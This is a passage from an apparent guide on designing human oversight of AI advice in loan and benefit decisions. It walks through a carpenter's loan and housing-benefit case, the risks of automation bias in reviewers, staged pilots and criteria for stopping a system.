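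| Have a second person read selected files independently | One reviewer's mistake harms an applicant | Weak | Perhaps one file in ten read twice | Share of decisions the second reviewer would change |
| Train and test reviewers on known errors | Reviewers do not recognise the system's mistakes | Moderate | Prepared files and staff time | Wrong advice rejected and right advice accepted |
| Tell affected people the reasons, the data and how to appeal | Nobody reports a mistake | Weak | More corrections and reviews | Share of wrong refusals that people challenge |

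An organisation that cannot afford all ten should probably begin with the evidence, the conflicting records and the rules for overriding. These are fairly cheap and useful even if the research on confidence displays or first judgements turns out to be wrong.

### How the Spanish guide compares

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has written a non-binding guide to human oversight under the AI Act. One example in the guide is a system that assesses families' applications for public aid and proposes an amount. An official checks each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances. The system records the proposed and final amounts, and the agency can switch it off immediately. Families receive the reasons in plain language, and if the agency refuses an application, the reasons include the conditions under which it would have accepted it.

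The guide therefore covers several of the ten criteria, but it does not address confidence in individual cases, the order in which an official sees the file and the advice, or the time she needs. For high-risk systems, it generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. An official with two minutes per family could follow this recommendation and still miss most of the errors.

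*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varying oversight with the stakes. People approve each decision that is above a certain value or affects a vulnerable group. For the rest, they monitor the system and handle exceptions. This leaves more time for the files that need it most but, like the routing described earlier, requires random checks of the other files.

AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong advice to test whether staff notice. It would allow this only in test environments, because wrong advice in live work could lead to a wrong decision. The test files described earlier give a more realistic result because they are mixed into the normal queue, and reviewers who know they are in a test may be unusually careful. An organisation that cannot reliably remove such files in time should follow AESIA's advice and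 accept that the results will probably overstate how often staff notice errors.

### One loan application, from intake to refusal

A self-employed carpenter asks a bank for €12,000. Her tax records show that her income fell from €2,500 to €1,720 a month after an injury. She adds a note that she is working again and has just repaid €4,000 of debt.

**Intake.** The credit report shows debts of €22,000, but the repayment on her bank statement is three days more recent. The software detects the conflict and makes no recommendation yet. The model assesses the application only after an employee confirms the payment and changes the figure to €18,000.

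In the **first view**, the loan officer sees the application, the documents and a short list of figures with their dates and sources, but not the recommendation. The bank also has to avoid revealing the recommendation by accident, for example by putting the file in a queue called "likely refusals".

**First judgement.** The bank asks for a first judgement on files from groups where the model is less accurate, such as self-employed applicants, and on a few other files chosen at random. The officer records "approve" because she expects the carpenter's income to recover.

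**Recommendation and confidence.** The screen now shows "Refuse. Estimated risk of default: 24%. Bank's limit: 20%. Estimates are less accurate for self-employed applicants." It does not show how often such refusals are right, because the bank cannot know. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, raises the same problem for audits of loan systems.

**Evidence.** The two main reasons for the recommendation, the lower income and the debts, appear below it, each beside its source document. A separate line lists what the model did not use, here the carpenter's note about her injury. This shows the officer where she may have information that the model lacked. It also reduces the risk that she will correct for something the model already accounted for, as some professionals may have done in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

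*CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk prototype, also shows the prediction, the relevant lending policy and the explanation separately, and leaves the decision to a person. Its components produced the expected outputs in tests, but such tests cannot show whether loan officers make better decisions with it.

**Decision.** In a similar loan scenario, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes that the officer consider exceptional circumstances such as temporary financial hardship. In this case, the officer phones the carpenter, who says a builder has promised her six months of work but has not yet signed a contract. The officer refuses the loan for now and notes that no document shows that the carpenter's income has recovered.

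**Second review.** Because she first chose approval and then switched to the model's refusal, the file goes to a second officer, who reads it without seeing the recommendation or her decision. In the earlier example of 200 loan cases, reviewers with Design B switched to the model's answer 39 times. If half of those switches were to refusal, this rule would send about one file in ten to a second officer. A very large loan or an unresolved conflict could also trigger a second review.

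Under this rule, an officer could avoid second reviews by recording "refuse" whenever she expects the model to refuse. The bank should therefore also send some randomly chosen refusals for second review, and it should not count a changed decision against the first officer.

The bank keeps a record of the officer's first judgement, the data and model version, everything the screen showed, the documents she opened, her note on the phone call, and both officers' decisions. In its guide, AESIA asks only for the proposed and final actions, which would not show that the officer had changed her mind.

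**Notice.** The second officer also refuses the application, and the bank sends the carpenter a letter with the two main reasons and the income and debt figures it used. The bank explains in the letter that a model recommended refusal and that two officers read the file. It also tells her how to correct a figure or ask for a review, and says it will reassess the application if she sends a signed contract. The offer to reassess comes from the officer's reasoning and would have been missing if the bank had copied the model's explanation into the letter.

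### The same applicant claims a benefit

Work remains slow, and the carpenter claims housing benefit. In this invented scheme, the income limit is €1,600 a month. Last year's tax record shows €1,720, but her accounts for the past three months show €1,450.

| Choice | Loan | Housing benefit | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model that estimates risk | Program that applies the income limit | The law already sets the rule |
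| Confidence | Estimated risk and the bank's limit | No percentage, but a list of doubtful facts | Entitlement depends on facts and law |
| First judgement | Approve or refuse | Which income figure counts | The calculation itself needs no second opinion |
| Second review | After a switch to refusal | Before any refusal based on a disputed fact | She may need the money for rent |
| Later checks | Repayments on approved loans | Experienced officials decide a sample again | They can check refusals as well |
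| Notice | Reasons and a change that might help | The rule, the figure used and how to appeal | She needs to know whether the office applied the rule correctly |

Which income figure to use is partly a legal question, because the scheme's rules determine which months count. A statement that she is "70% likely to be entitled" would not answer it. The official reads the rule, finds that it refers to the past three months, and selects €1,450. The program then grants the benefit.

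If the official had used the older figure, the counterfactual "you would have qualified with €120 less income a month" would be true. As advice it would be absurd, because it would encourage the carpenter to turn down work. It could still help her find the mistake if the letter also gave the tax year the figure came from.

Some benefit decisions are more like the loan decision because they rely on predictions. AESIA's aid system predicts the risk of social exclusion, which no rule can calculate exactly, so officials using it need evidence of how accurate its predictions are. Officials also need this evidence for fraud flags, most of which were wrong in the earlier example.

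### How the parts can undermine one another

A persuasive explanation could cancel a low-confidence warning if the reviewer reads a few words of caution followed by a fluent paragraph in favour of the recommendation. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate.

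Warren and colleagues tested the effect more directly and did not clearly find it. When the language model's certainty was low, people used its verdict 50% of the time if they saw an explanation of the verdict and 44% of the time if they saw only a restatement, a difference that could be due to chance. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations improved trust calibration mainly when people also had suitable confidence information.

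A bank should therefore test its warnings with and without the explanation. Until it has the results, the bank would be sensible to describe what is doubtful about a low-confidence recommendation, such as "income based on last year's tax record", instead of giving general arguments for it. Gor and colleagues found that confidence alone did not strongly predict whether their trivia teams switched answers, but the quality of the explanation made a substantial difference.

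Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to study people who judged recommended changes to shift plans. With an explanation on the screen, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They valued the explanations but accepted the recommendations about as often as without them. As described earlier, fewer of Warren's participants opened all the documents when they had an explanation. One remedy is to keep the explanation to a line or two and place it beside the document.

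An explanation written for one purpose may not serve another. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness in parole decisions. People agreed with the AI in 57% of cases with these explanations and 59% without them, so the explanations did not measurably reduce automation bias.

Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion still leaves many errors for the other parts of the design to catch. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people decided first, and when the AI's suggestion differed from their choice, they rejected right suggestions about half the time and accepted wrong ones about a third of the time.

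Even a warning on the right file adds work. Suppose a loan officer has seven hours to review forty files. Thirty need 8 minutes each and the ten with warnings need 18 minutes each, which fills her day exactly. If the bank lowers the threshold for warnings and fifteen files now have them, she needs another 50 minutes. She may then ignore some warnings or rush the other files, and the confidence display will seem to have failed. The bank can avoid this by giving her fewer files whenever it increases the number of warnings.

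She also has to be free to act on what she finds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes authority in its principles for oversight, meaning that staff whose employer measures how many cases they complete can override the system without hurting their careers. This is a principle, not a test result, but the Polish employment offices described earlier show what can happen without it.

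### When to use a simpler model or no AI advice

Nine of the principles that Hughes and colleagues collected concern whether a system needs an explanation. An organisation should first ask whether it needs the AI's advice.

If a rule settles the case, as with the housing benefit, the organisation should program the rule. If the case needs a prediction, the organisation should compare a complex model with a simple scorecard, as described earlier, and choose the scorecard when reviewers make about as many correct final decisions with it as with the complex model.

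The comparison should also include reviewers who have no advice but the same amount of time. Suppose reviewers without advice decide 780 of 1,000 test files correctly, spending ten minutes on each. With the advice, an explanation and a first judgement, they decide 790 correctly but need thirteen minutes per file. The ten additional correct decisions take 50 more hours. If reviewers with thirteen minutes and no advice also reached 790, the improvement would come from the extra time, and the bank could achieve it without the model.

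Some organisations have too few cases to check whether a model's advice is good. A small grant scheme with 60 applications a year would see only about 12 errors a year from a model that is right 80% of the time, and a year's estimate of the model's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. By the time the scheme had enough cases to examine separate groups, the applicants or the rules would probably have changed.

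Some offices don't have enough staff to review each case properly. If officials have only two minutes for a decision that needs ten, they will mostly confirm what the system recommends. The office should then hire more staff, accept that its decisions are in effect automated and meet the legal conditions for that, or stop showing officials the recommendations.

An AI that makes no recommendations can still find documents, compare dates and point out conflicting figures. For the carpenter's loan, these functions corrected the debt figure before anyone assessed the application.

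### A staged pilot

An organisation can introduce a design in four stages to limit the harm if the design is bad. The numbers below are examples, and the organisation would have to adjust them to fit its own cases.

In the first stage, the bank uses closed files, without reviewers, to check the model's accuracy, the confidence figures for each group and whether the explanations match the model. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people.

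In the second stage, reviewers decide test files with no advice, with advice alone and with the full design. For a study of medical images, Stumpf and colleagues suggest giving wrong advice in about three of 20 cases, because frequent errors quickly destroy trust. At that rate, if 40 reviewers each decide 20 loan files under each condition, the bank gets 120 responses to wrong advice in each of the two conditions with advice. If reviewers rejected 76% of the wrong advice, the margin of error would be about 8 points, or more if some reviewers made most of the mistakes. At ten minutes per file, the test takes 400 hours of staff time, which is expensive but much cheaper than a failed launch.

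In the third stage, the model assesses new applications but reviewers do not see its advice, so it puts no applicant at risk. The bank learns whether the software can process real documents and whether the model's recommendations resemble those in the earlier tests.

In the fourth stage, a random half of the files come with advice. Experienced officers recheck a sample from both halves without knowing which files came with advice. The bank can then compare the two groups of decisions, including the refusals.

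### When to stop

The bank should set its stopping criteria before the fourth stage, while nobody has an interest in defending the results.

| Problem | Stop the advice if |
|---|---|
| Data fault | The system uses outdated or mixed-up records in several files |
| Worse decisions | Rechecks find clearly more errors with advice than without it |
| Unequal harm | Wrong refusals become clearly more common in any group |
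| Review in name only | Reviewers decide more than 10% of files without opening a document |
| Too little time | Average review time stays below the tested minimum for two weeks |
| Missing records | The bank cannot reconstruct what a reviewer saw |

A data fault or missing records should stop the advice at once. The bank should be slower to act on error rates, because they go up and down by chance. If it checks them weekly for twelve weeks, each time with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. To reduce that chance, the bank could plan only two or three formal checks, or require stronger evidence at each weekly check.

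Someone also needs the power to stop the system the same day. AESIA's guide mentions a plan for continuing the work. The bank's plan should include enough officers who still decide some files without the system's advice, or a manager may keep a faulty model running because nobody can do the work without it.

Before restarting the system, the bank should find out which part failed. If reviewers opened the right documents but still accepted wrong advice, the evidence may be unclear or the explanation too persuasive. If they never opened the documents, the bank should look first at their workload and targets. It should also reopen the files that the fault may have affected and write to any applicants it wrongly refused, since they cannot know that the system had a problem.
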